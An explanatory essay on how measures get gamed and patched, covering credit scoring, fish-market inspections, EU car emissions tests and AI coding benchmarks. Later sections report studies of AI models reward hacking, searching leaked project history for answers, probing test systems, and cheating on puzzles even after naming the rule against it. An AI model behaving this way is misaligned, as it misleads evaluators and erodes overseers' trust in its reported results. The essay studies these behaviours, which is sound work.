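Hiding files doesn't help when the score depends on behaviour that people can freely change. Many lenders in Kenya decide whom to lend to, and how much, by analysing how applicants use their phones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a press report about a swindler who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's decisions for months, then took $30,000 in a day.

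Hardt and colleagues had shown in theory how to build a scoring rule that accounts for gaming, provided the scorer knows roughly how hard gaming is. Björkegren and colleagues measured that difficulty. They recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi to install an app that recorded their phone use and paid them each week. The payment didn't depend on behaviour in some weeks, while in others the app paid for one specific behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call.

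The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by *d* units costs a person ½*cd*², so each further unit costs more than the last. Someone who earns *β* per unit will continue until the next unit costs *β*, which happens at *d* = *β*/*c*. They estimated *c*, in US cents, at about 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. A reward of one cent per action would produce about 29 extra texts a week but only about two extra calls.

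They then built two rules for guessing whether someone had a high income. The ordinary rule used the phone behavior that had predicted income before anyone had a reason to game it. It added 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 cents for each text received, and subtracted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The rule designed to withstand gaming added 0.54 cents for each call made and subtracted 0.11 cents for each text sent. It dropped the amount for texts received overall and subtracted 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening, because evening texts were harder to change.

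Texting also got less weight because some people could game it more easily than others, the problem that Frankel and Kartik describe. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th.

In the final weeks, the app offered participants up to $10 if it guessed that they had a high income or some other trait. Some participants saw only this offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn by changing each behaviour. The table gives the typical difference between what the app paid people and what their real traits entitled them to, averaged over all traits.

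| Condition | Ordinary rule | Rule designed for gaming |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23 per cent. Switching to the rule designed to account for gaming, and disclosing that instead, would increase error by only 9.3 per cent over the secret ordinary rule. When both rules were disclosed, the new rule's error was 11 per cent lower than the ordinary rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. When both were secret, their errors differed by only 2 per cent, which could well be chance. People who didn't know the formula weren't good at gaming it. About 61 per cent of the estimated changes in their behaviour went against what the rule rewarded, while among people who had seen the formula, about 75 per cent went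 the rewarded way.

Phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income, and both rules' typical errors were about as large as the average payment. For income alone, the two disclosed rules didn't differ significantly. The experiment is good evidence that a scorer can limit the damage from gaming, but it doesn't show that phone records are a sound basis for lending. Its disclosed formulas were unusually easy to game because they used at most three behaviours and came with a calculator.

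When nobody had a reason to game, the new rule's error was only 8 cents higher, because it gave less weight to some informative behaviour. The scorer also has to pay for weeks of experiments. As a cheaper alternative, Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people to guess how much Kenyans would change each behaviour. The manipulation costs estimated from these guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured ones. Even so, using them in simulations made the rule much better for one of two traits and made little difference for the other.

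Simpler approaches did worse in the simulations. Dropping every behaviour that was easy to change also discarded useful information. Repeatedly refitting the ordinary rule, much as Google keeps updating its rankings, nearly matched the new rule after about four rounds but then got worse. For guessing intelligence, repeated refitting eventually did worse than never refitting.

### Audits and penalties

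An audit leaves the exploit available but makes using it risky. Chile bans the sale of hake, an overfished species, every September while the fish breed. In 2015, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak worked with the national fisheries agency to test different ways of inspecting street markets (*Slippery Fish*, 2022). They randomly chose 83 of 106 groups of vendors for inspection. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

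The agency's goal was to stop hake sales, but inspectors could act only on the hake they found. The researchers therefore sent people posing as ordinary customers, who made about 900 visits to stalls and tried to buy hake. Their reports were a held-out measure because nobody used them to fine vendors.

A hypothetical vendor who makes $20 a day selling hake illegally shows how inspections can fail. If inspectors come one day in five and always find fish on display, selling openly costs an average of $40 a day in fines, so the vendor stops. If the vendor hides the fish and inspectors miss it three times in four, the average fine falls to $10 a day and selling is profitable again. If inspectors always come on Tuesdays, the vendor can sell openly the rest of the week.

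Inspections at unpredictable times reduced the share of stalls where the shoppers could buy hake by 19 percentage points. Inspections on a regular schedule reduced it by about 6 points, which was not statistically significant. Both reductions are in addition to the fall in sales during September in markets without inspections. Vendors moved between markets on different days of the week and sold more hake in the places and on the days that inspectors had not visited. This is consistent with vendors learning the schedule. However, this part of the evidence isn't randomised, because the agency chose which markets to visit within each group.

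Vendors also learned to pass inspections. Some hid hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and said they had caught it legally in August. The ban covered frozen hake too, but inspectors rarely fined these vendors, many of whom told undercover shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh. By the end of the month, nearly 70 per cent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were hiding or freezing it. After inspections began, the shoppers saw neither practice in markets far from the inspected areas.

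The agency would have overestimated its success if it had counted only the fish on display. Inspections reduced sales of fresh, visible hake by about 18 points, but sales of hake in any form fell by only 13, and the smaller drop could be due to chance. Fining vendors for "frozen" hake would have fixed part of this measurement problem.

Inspecting more often didn't clearly help. Weekly visits reduced sales by 16 points and twice-weekly visits by 7. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggest that vendors learned from each visit what inspectors overlooked, so they learned faster when visits were more frequent. However, the difference between the two schedules was not statistically significant, and the experiment lasted only a month. In the researchers' model, frequent visits work better in the long run, once vendors have nothing left to learn.

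The researchers also tested letters, flyers and posters asking residents not to buy hake in September. This campaign cut sales by an estimated 13 points, and where it ran alone, no vendors hid or froze their fish. It worked by making hake less profitable, so vendors had less to gain from any exploit. It was almost as cost-effective as the inspections, and the government later expanded it.

Surprise visits cost the agency more because inspectors had to be available for longer periods. A vendor with no hake to hide loses little by not knowing when inspectors will come. But the number of fish stalls fell in inspected markets, so some customers may also have had less legal fish to choose from.

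### Secrecy and randomness

The Chilean vendors knew the rule and the penalty but not the day of the inspection. A scorer can also keep people uncertain about what will count. The economist Edward Lazear analysed this in 2006, comparing exam content with the placement of speed traps.

Suppose a course has ten topics, the exam covers two, and being able to answer each question is worth 10 to a pupil. If the teacher announces the two topics, pupils learn only those. If the teacher doesn't, each topic has a one-in-five chance of appearing, so learning it is worth 2 on average. Pupils will then learn all ten topics if the effort for each is 1 on the same scale, but none if it is 3. Secrecy works well when learning is easy, but it can make pupils who find it hard give up. Doubling the value of each answer would make each topic worth 4, enough for both kinds of pupil to learn everything. Similarly,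 random speed checks slow drivers on the whole road only if the fine is large enough given the chance of being caught.

In 2018 Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer studied a worker who knows better than the employer which of two tasks is easier. Suppose the worker has ten hours, and each hour earns 1.1 points on the easier task and 1 point on the other. If the employer pays for every point, the worker spends all ten hours on the easier task. But if the employer will toss a coin afterwards and pay for only one task, ten hours on the easier task earns either 11 points or nothing, an average of 5.5. Five hours on each earns either 5.5 or 5, an average of 5.25. Most people would give up an average of a quarter of a point to avoid the risk of earning nothing, so they would do both tasks.

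Opaque pay can balance a worker's effort across tasks only if the worker dislikes risk. A worker who cared only about average pay would still spend every hour on the easier task. Because the method works by exposing workers to risk, they may want higher pay in return.

Publishing the rule also has advantages. If studying is the easiest way to gain marks, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, telling students how the college awards marks encourages them to study. Manheim points out that a secret measure can motivate people only if they understand the goal without it. Publication also lets people challenge mistakes. A family that doesn't know how officials calculated its poverty score can hardly show that the score is wrong. European data protection law requires organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions.

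Secret rules also tend to become known. People can work out a rule by watching who gets rewarded, and Manheim warns that managers may reveal it if their own performance depends on the results. People with the right contacts or enough patience, like the swindler with 30 SIM cards, then learn the rule before everyone else. Based on the Kenyan experiment, a lender in the same position could avoid this by publishing a rule designed to account for gaming and accepting an error about 9 per cent higher.

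A scorer can publish part of the system and keep the rest uncertain. Teachers do this when they publish a syllabus but not the exam questions. Under the Ladder, contestants similarly know the scoring rule but learn less about each result. Manheim suggests publishing the measures and deciding their weights afterwards, perhaps by a random draw described in advance. Such a draw makes it harder for officials to choose weights that favour their friends. But people may think it unfair that luck affects their score, and they have to wait longer to find out what they did well.

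Hidden checks may even encourage some exploits. Thaman linked up to seven tasks into chains and found that exploit rates rose sharply in chains of five. The fifth task was the first that the grader judged on data the model couldn't see. Thaman attributes the rise to the model having more reason to take a shortcut when it can't check its own work. Exploit rates levelled off in chains of six and seven, which gives some support to this explanation over the alternative that models exploit more because longer chains are harder.

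### Replacing the measure

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and developers widely used it to compare their models' programming ability. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the benchmark contains 500 bugs and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a copy of a project and must change the code so that it passes the tests.

In September 2025, researchers at Meta reported that the copies of software projects used in a coding test could still contain each project's later history, including the change that fixed the fault the models were asked to repair. Some models had searched that history and found the answer. The test's maintainers could close this exploit by deleting the later history from each copy.

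Other problems were harder to repair. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that developers stop using the test. One reason was contamination. The projects are public, so a model may have been trained on the solutions, which are harder to delete from a trained model than from a folder.

The other reason was that many of the tests were faulty. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, so OpenAI checked whether the models or the tests were responsible. It examined the tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6 per cent of the total, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of these had tests that rejected working solutions. That is at least 16 per cent of all 500 tasks. If those tests rejected every solution except the original one, a model that had never seen the originals could score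 at most about 84 per cent. A model that had memorised them could score higher, so a higher score near the top of the ranking could come from memorisation rather than better programming.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited it too and estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken. That figure isn't directly comparable with the one from the earlier audit, which looked only at tasks that models often failed and so gives a minimum. Still, a new measure can have its own faults, and users will know less about them than about the old measure's faults.

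Replacing a test also makes progress harder to follow. If a model scores 80 per cent on the old test and 50 per cent on the new one, its developer can't tell from those numbers how much of the fall comes from harder tasks and how much from solutions the model had memorised. Running the same models on both tests for a while would help. Researchers did something similar in a school district that had changed its mathematics test, by giving pupils the old test again.

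A scorer can also add measures rather than replace them. Manheim notes that if a school system bases half its marks on reading and half on arithmetic, science, art and physical education count for nothing, so even a rough measure of those subjects can reduce the pressure to neglect them. Several measures are also harder to game than one, provided they have different weaknesses. If two checks each miss 10 per cent of bad answers independently, only 1 per cent get past both, but if the same trick defeats both checks, 10 per cent still get through. More exams, for instance, won't help if pupils can cheat in all of them. Each new measure also brings new exploits that somebody has to look for.

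Manheim also suggests using a measure as a minimum standard, so that people gain nothing by scoring above it. This reduces the pressure on people well above the standard, but it creates the kind of cut-off that drew so much gaming in Colombia. A limit can also become a target. When regulators capped the hours airline crews could work, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible, and some crews may have ended up working more than before.

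Many exploits are easier to deal with before a measure comes into use. Manheim advises scorers to imagine how they would game a proposed measure, and to schedule reviews for after people have had time to adapt to it. Someone who had imagined gaming Thaman's ordinary set-up would probably have noticed the file of answers next to the log. But Manheim warns scorers against adding a detailed requirement for every trick they imagine. A school that measures teachers' classroom hours may discourage them from planning lessons. If it then prescribes hours for planning as well, teachers lose the freedom to spend their time where it would help pupils most.

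## What happens after an exploit is closed

A patch usually leaves the reward in place, so anyone who was gaming the score still has a reason to look for another way. Google's updates removed review spam, but some of it returned within weeks or months. Chilean fish sellers began hiding their hake within a month of the first inspections. A new exploit can appear whether a patch removed most of the gaming or merely moved it elsewhere, so a scorer has to measure how much gaming remains to tell which happened.

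What happens after a patch depends largely on whether it blocks one way of using the gap between proxy and goal (a symptom patch) or narrows the gap itself (a mechanism patch). Suppose a delivery firm pays drivers for each parcel they mark as delivered, and some drivers mark parcels that are still in the van. If the firm bans marking before nine o'clock, those drivers can do it at five past nine. If it instead pays only when the customer enters a code, drivers can't complete the record alone, although they could still phone the customer and ask for the code.

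### Carbon dioxide tests for cars

Until 2007, no European policy depended directly on a car's official fuel consumption. The European Union then announced limits on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each carmaker's new cars, and several countries tied car taxes to the same figures. The EU phased in its limits between 2012 and 2015. Carmakers that left their model ranges unchanged would have owed an average fine of €1,250 per car. The official figures came from a laboratory test in which a driver drove the car at a fixed series of speeds on a kind of treadmill.

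Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared these figures with the fuel that drivers in the Netherlands bought, using records of 24 million fill-ups by about 266,000 drivers, most of them in company cars. Cars released in the late 1990s used roughly 12 per cent more fuel on the road than in the test, and cars released in 2014 used almost 55 per cent more. Official consumption had fallen from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres in 2006 to less than 4, but road consumption was still 5.9. They estimate that about 65 per cent of the official improvement since the policy began was false.

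Carmakers could remove optional equipment from the test car, tape over its seams, take off the side mirrors, over-inflate the tyres and tune the engine to the test's exact sequence of speeds. The rules didn't expressly forbid modified test cars, and the facilities that ran the tests depended on carmakers for their funding.

Reynaert and Sallee inferred gaming from the growing gap rather than observing it directly, so they had to rule out other explanations. After they accounted for changes in the mix of models, the distance people drove, the season, the age of the cars and errors in mileage readings, the gap still reached 30 to 50 per cent by 2014. If owners of economical cars had become careless about fuel, the gap should have grown faster for diesels, which are cheaper to run, but it didn't. The gap grew for every large carmaker, and by about the same amount across models. The main weakness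 is the lack of a comparison group, because the limits applied to all carmakers at once.

*From Laboratory to Road International* (2017), a report by the International Council on Clean Transportation, found that the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption grew much less in the United States than in the EU. American regulators could fine carmakers that misstated fuel economy, while the EU had no central authority with that power. But American law also specified the test car in more detail, so the comparison can't separate the effect of penalties from that of a stricter test.

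Car buyers probably gained from the gaming overall. Honest compliance with the emissions limits would have pushed carmakers to sell more small, efficient cars that many buyers liked less. Gaming let carmakers avoid the cost of that shift, and competition made them pass much of the saving on in lower prices. Some buyers also chose the wrong car because they believed the official figure, but in Reynaert and Sallee's simulations this loss was about a tenth of the gain from lower prices. Buyers therefore had less reason to demand a better test than the size of the deception suggests. Without the emissions limits, buyers would have lost from the gaming, because carmakers could have charged more for cars that only looked economical. The calculation of buyers' gains also leaves out the climate benefit of the missing emissions cuts, which was worth about $1.2 billion a year between 2010 and 2014,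 at $40 per ton of carbon.

### A new test and a new baseline

The EU began replacing the old test in September 2017 with one designed to resemble real driving more closely. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, tracked the gap using fuel records that German drivers had uploaded to a website. It was 4 per cent for cars registered in 2001 and peaked at about 37 per cent in 2016. (These are mostly private cars, which may be why the gap is smaller than in the Dutch data.) Under the new test, the gap fell to about 8 per cent in 2018, then rose to 11 to 12 per cent for cars registered between 2021 and 2023.

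Part of the early improvement may have come from carmakers gaming the new test in the opposite direction. Council of the EU documents set the 2025 limit at 15 per cent below the 2021 level, and results from the new test would determine that level. For a few years carmakers therefore wanted low figures under the old test, which still decided whether they met the current limit, and high figures under the new one. In 2018 the European Commission found signs that some were inflating the new figures. The campaign group Transport & Environment, citing a Commission paper, reported that they tested cars with depleted batteries, changed the gear-shift patterns and declared higher values than they had measured. Carmakers denied any trickery.

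Transport & Environment's *Documents reveal* gives an example of a car that should test at 100 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. Manipulating the test raises this to 105, and declaring a higher value than the one measured brings it to about 110. A 15 per cent cut from 110 is 93.5, so the carmaker would have to improve the real car by only 6.5 per cent. An inflated figure also makes the gap between official and road emissions look smaller. If the same car emitted 119 grams on the road, the gap would appear to be 8 per cent instead of 19. Some of the growth in the gap since 2018 could come from carmakers no longer having a reason to inflate their figures.

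Since 2021, new cars have had to carry a meter that records their fuel use. Díaz and colleagues analysed the official data from these meters for nearly eight million cars.

| Year of registration | Road emissions above official figure: petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid cars | Road emissions above official figure: plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

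The Commission's first figures for 2021 cars, reported in Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*, put real-world emissions above official values by 23.7 per cent for petrol and 18.1 per cent for diesel, but the later data cover several times as many cars. The 2023 sample is smaller than those for the previous two years and may contain too many expensive models. The European Environment Agency has since released a dataset covering 9.9 million cars and vans registered up to 2024.

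Gaming does not explain all of an 18 per cent gap, since no laboratory test includes every hill, traffic jam and cold morning. The gap has barely changed for ordinary cars. Plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on fuel, pose a different problem because their official figure depends on an assumption about how much of their driving is electric. Suppose a car emits nothing on its battery and 160 grams per kilometre on petrol. If the formula assumes 80 per cent electric driving, the official figure is 32 grams. If only 20 per cent of driving is electric, the car emits an average of 128. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 averaged 28 grams in the test and 139 on the road, according to Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids now emit five times, on average, what official tests claim*.

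The official figures for these cars improved much more than their emissions did, but the data don't establish that this was displacement, with carmakers moving from taping seams to using a generous formula. The limits were also getting stricter, which would have made plug-in hybrids attractive whatever happened to the old exploit, and drivers decide whether to plug in.

Across all new cars, official emissions fell by 28 per cent between 2018 and 2023, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that road emissions fell by 15 per cent. Without fully electric cars, official emissions fell by 16 per cent and estimated road emissions by 1 per cent. The road estimates probably understate the fall a little, because they rely on the German drivers' records for 2018 and on the meters for 2023, and the German records show smaller gaps than the meters do for the same years. If the 2018 estimate is too low by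 the same margin, road emissions without electric cars fell by about 6 or 7 per cent, which is still less than half the official fall.

The EU corrected the plug-in formula in 2025 and plans another correction for 2027. Newmobility.news (2026) reports that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend later corrections, so even an effective patch may not last. The Commission must also decide by the end of 2026 whether adjusting each carmaker's results with the road data is feasible from 2030. This would be much closer to a mechanism patch than any list of banned test tricks, because a carmaker would gain little from a car that saved fuel only in the laboratory. It would also give carmakers a reason to care what the meters record.

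### Patching in a loop

Regulators may take years to close a loophole, so few people see a long series of patches to the same rule. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) sped up this process with a simulation called SocioHack. In 32 of its environments, they reconstructed real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. One of these environments uses an airline's ticket contract and gives a traveller points for arriving cheaply.

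A language model reads the rules and the scoring formula and writes a plan, without being told to look for loopholes. A second model identifies the actions in the plan and calculates the score. The reward in training depends on this score. After each round, the system adds a rule prohibiting each successful exploit, and any later plan that breaks the rule earns nothing.

On average, the model's plans matched 61 per cent of the amendments that real authorities had made. In the airline environment, a single plan matched nine out of ten. That plan included buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city, leaving at the stopover, and taking only hand luggage so that no suitcase would travel on.

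Training contributed less to this result than the headline figure suggests. An untrained copy that wrote the same number of plans, with no patches or feedback, matched 54 per cent. The loopholes were public, so the model's pretraining data could have included them. In 20 fictional rule systems with planted loopholes, the untrained copy matched 61 per cent and the trained model 52 per cent. SocioHack is therefore better evidence about how a model responds to patches than about how it discovers loopholes.

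Liu and colleagues extended five environments from 10 rounds to 100, and the model kept finding new loopholes until the end. Many of its later plans reused the old exploit and changed only the details named in the patch. This happened, for example, in environments based on credit cards and drug patents.

The drug patent environment in SocioHack has a real counterpart in American law. A company that sues a cheaper rival for patent infringement can delay the rival's approval by 30 months. Companies used to obtain several such delays in a row, but in 2003 Congress limited them to one. Companies could also pay a rival to wait, and in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that such payments could violate competition law. Bills now before Congress would restrict another tactic, moving patients to a slightly altered drug shortly before the old one loses protection. Each reform addressed a particular way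 of delaying competition, but delay itself stayed profitable. In SocioHack, the model found exploits that required these reforms in the same order. Its training data may have included this history, and Liu and colleagues describe the match as a tendency rather than a rule.

Larger penalties had little effect. When the researchers multiplied every negative term in the scoring formulas by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them. A penalty deters only plans that trigger it, and a plan that complies with a rule's wording may not trigger it, however large the penalty is.

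The simulation may exaggerate how long the search for new loopholes continues. A permitted plan earned a bonus only if it beat the best score so far, so training always pushed the model towards something new. A real firm that loses one loophole may find honest business profitable enough. One AI model, Gemini-3-flash, both calculated the scores and judged whether a plan matched a historical amendment. It agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 matches, but nobody checked the simulated consequences against what happened in the real economy. Courts can also reject a scheme that follows a rule's wording but defeats its purpose, while SocioHack's prohibitions depended on wording. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as an estimate of real damage.

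### Telling models not to cheat

The easiest patch for an AI model is an instruction not to cheat. Kouremetis and colleagues ran every model on their 23 hacking puzzles under three conditions. The first had no rule against cheating. The second told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the answer. The third, the severe version, listed the forbidden actions and told the model that the evaluators were monitoring the run and that cheating would mean automatic failure.

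| Instruction | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Runs with a web search for the answer | Runs that probed the test system | Average share of puzzles solved cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 161 | 15 | 26.1% |
| Ordinary | 18.6% | 76 | 29 | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 25 | 20 | 34.4% |

Most of the cheating that the instructions stopped did not reappear in another form that the auditors could recognise, and the models solved more puzzles honestly. Between the first and last conditions, runs with a forbidden web search fell by 136. Runs in which a model probed the test system, looking through its files and settings for the answer, rose by 5, an increase small enough to be chance. Seven models that had not probed without a rule began to do so under the severe one, which looks like displacement on a very small scale. Google's two models accounted for 12 of the 29 cases of probing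 under the ordinary instruction.

In a blog post about the study, Kouremetis and colleagues wrote that the instructions had backfired for four models, which cheated more when told not to. The full paper no longer supports this. The researchers ran each combination of model, puzzle and instruction only once, and they calculate that two identical runs of the whole set could differ by about four puzzles by chance. Most of the increases were smaller than that. The largest was for Gemini 3 Flash, which tried to cheat on 7 puzzles with no instruction against cheating, 16 with the ordinary instruction and none with the severe one. Its sessions under the ordinary instruction were unusually long, and one odd result of this size isn't surprising among 22 models.

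An instruction leaves the exploit available and affects only a model's willingness to use it. Under the severe version of the instruction, eight models still passed at least one puzzle by cheating, and in seven cases a model mentioned the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. The severe version also told models that someone was watching, so some of the drop in cheating might disappear in ordinary use, as peralice's experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 suggests. A related risk is that training a model against a detector can produce gaming that the detector misses.

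### Looking for answers that aren't there

Models may still try to use an exploit after a scorer has removed it completely. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave eight AI models 20 difficult repair jobs from three large software projects, including Linux. Copies of such projects have sometimes contained the later fix, so Gui deleted all later history. Gui also blocked the internet and ran each model three times on each job.

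Nearly every model looked for the correction anyway. They usually tried to solve the problem first and began searching when they got stuck. They searched the project's history for later versions, then its internal storage for deleted fragments, and then the rest of the computer. In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark whose builders might have left the correction behind. It checked several places, found nothing and returned to the job. No model searched on two of the simplest jobs, one of which was to correct an email address in a copyright notice.

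Gui argues that models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer. The searches were specialised and similar across models, as such training would produce. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran for comparison, hardly searched, so being good at programming doesn't inevitably lead to the behaviour. Other experiments show that the process Gui proposes can happen. Khalifa and colleagues found that models that had learned to disable one test went on to exploit different ones. In SocioHack, models trained on historical rules found more loopholes in unfamiliar, invented rules than models trained directly on the invented ones.

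But Gui didn't train any models or compare versions from before and after training, and the developers' training environments aren't public. The models could have read about leaked corrections, which programmers have discussed openly since 2025. They could also have worked out the idea themselves, as the DeepSeek model's reasoning suggests. Some of the searches may not have been cheating. A stuck programmer might reasonably check whether someone has already fixed the fault, and the instructions Gui describes encouraged the models to use their tools. Gui accepts that looking through installed packages was legitimate on one job, and the same could be true of some searches on others.

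The claim is plausible but unproven. Researchers could test it directly by training one copy of a model in environments that leak answers and another in the same environments without the leaks, then giving both Gui's jobs. If only the first copy searched, the leaks in training would be the cause.

If Gui is right, repairing the environment may not remove the habit quickly, even with further training. Reinforcement learning commonly rewards an attempt as a whole. A model that spends ten steps looking for a leaked answer and then solves the problem honestly gets full reward, so training can reinforce the search along with the solution. A small penalty for each step would discourage the search, but also useful checks. Instructions might help too. Gui cites audits in which models still looked for shortcuts after their internet access was cut off, but did so less when the instructions named the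 forbidden routes.

### When patches converge

Whether a sequence of patches comes to an end depends partly on how many new exploits each one opens. If every patch opens *m* new exploits on average, closing one exploit and all its descendants takes

1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1/(1 − *m*)

patches, provided *m* is less than 1. That is 2 patches if *m* is 0.5 and 10 if it is 0.9. If *m* is 1 or more, the expected number has no limit. Detailed rules tend to raise *m*, because each definition and exception gives people something new to work around.

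The scorer doesn't have to close every exploit, however, because gaming also stops when the best remaining exploit is worth less than it costs to find and use. Suppose the first exploit earns 100, a new one costs 20 to find and use, and each patch leaves a next-best exploit worth 70 per cent of the last. The exploits are then worth 100, 70, 49, 34, 24 and 17, so gaming stops after five patches. If AI models reduce the cost of finding and using an exploit to 5, the scorer needs nine patches. If each patch only changes the wording and the next exploit is still worth 100, no number of patches is enough.

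In most of SocioHack's five environments, the highest scores came early and many later exploits earned little, which suggests that some of the patches worked. SocioHack is more pessimistic and concludes that patching and exploiting never settle down, because the number of loopholes kept rising through all 100 rounds. A regulator would also want to know how much harm the remaining exploits did, which a score can't show if it is itself a poor proxy.

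Patches also have to arrive faster than exploits spread, and the reward for gaming has to stay roughly constant. European carmakers faced stricter limits every few years, so a trick that wasn't worth the effort in 2015 could be worth it by 2025. The new test seems to have held up fairly well so far for ordinary cars, but the EU left an assumption about drivers in the formula for plug-in hybrids, and the gap for those cars grew by about half in two years.
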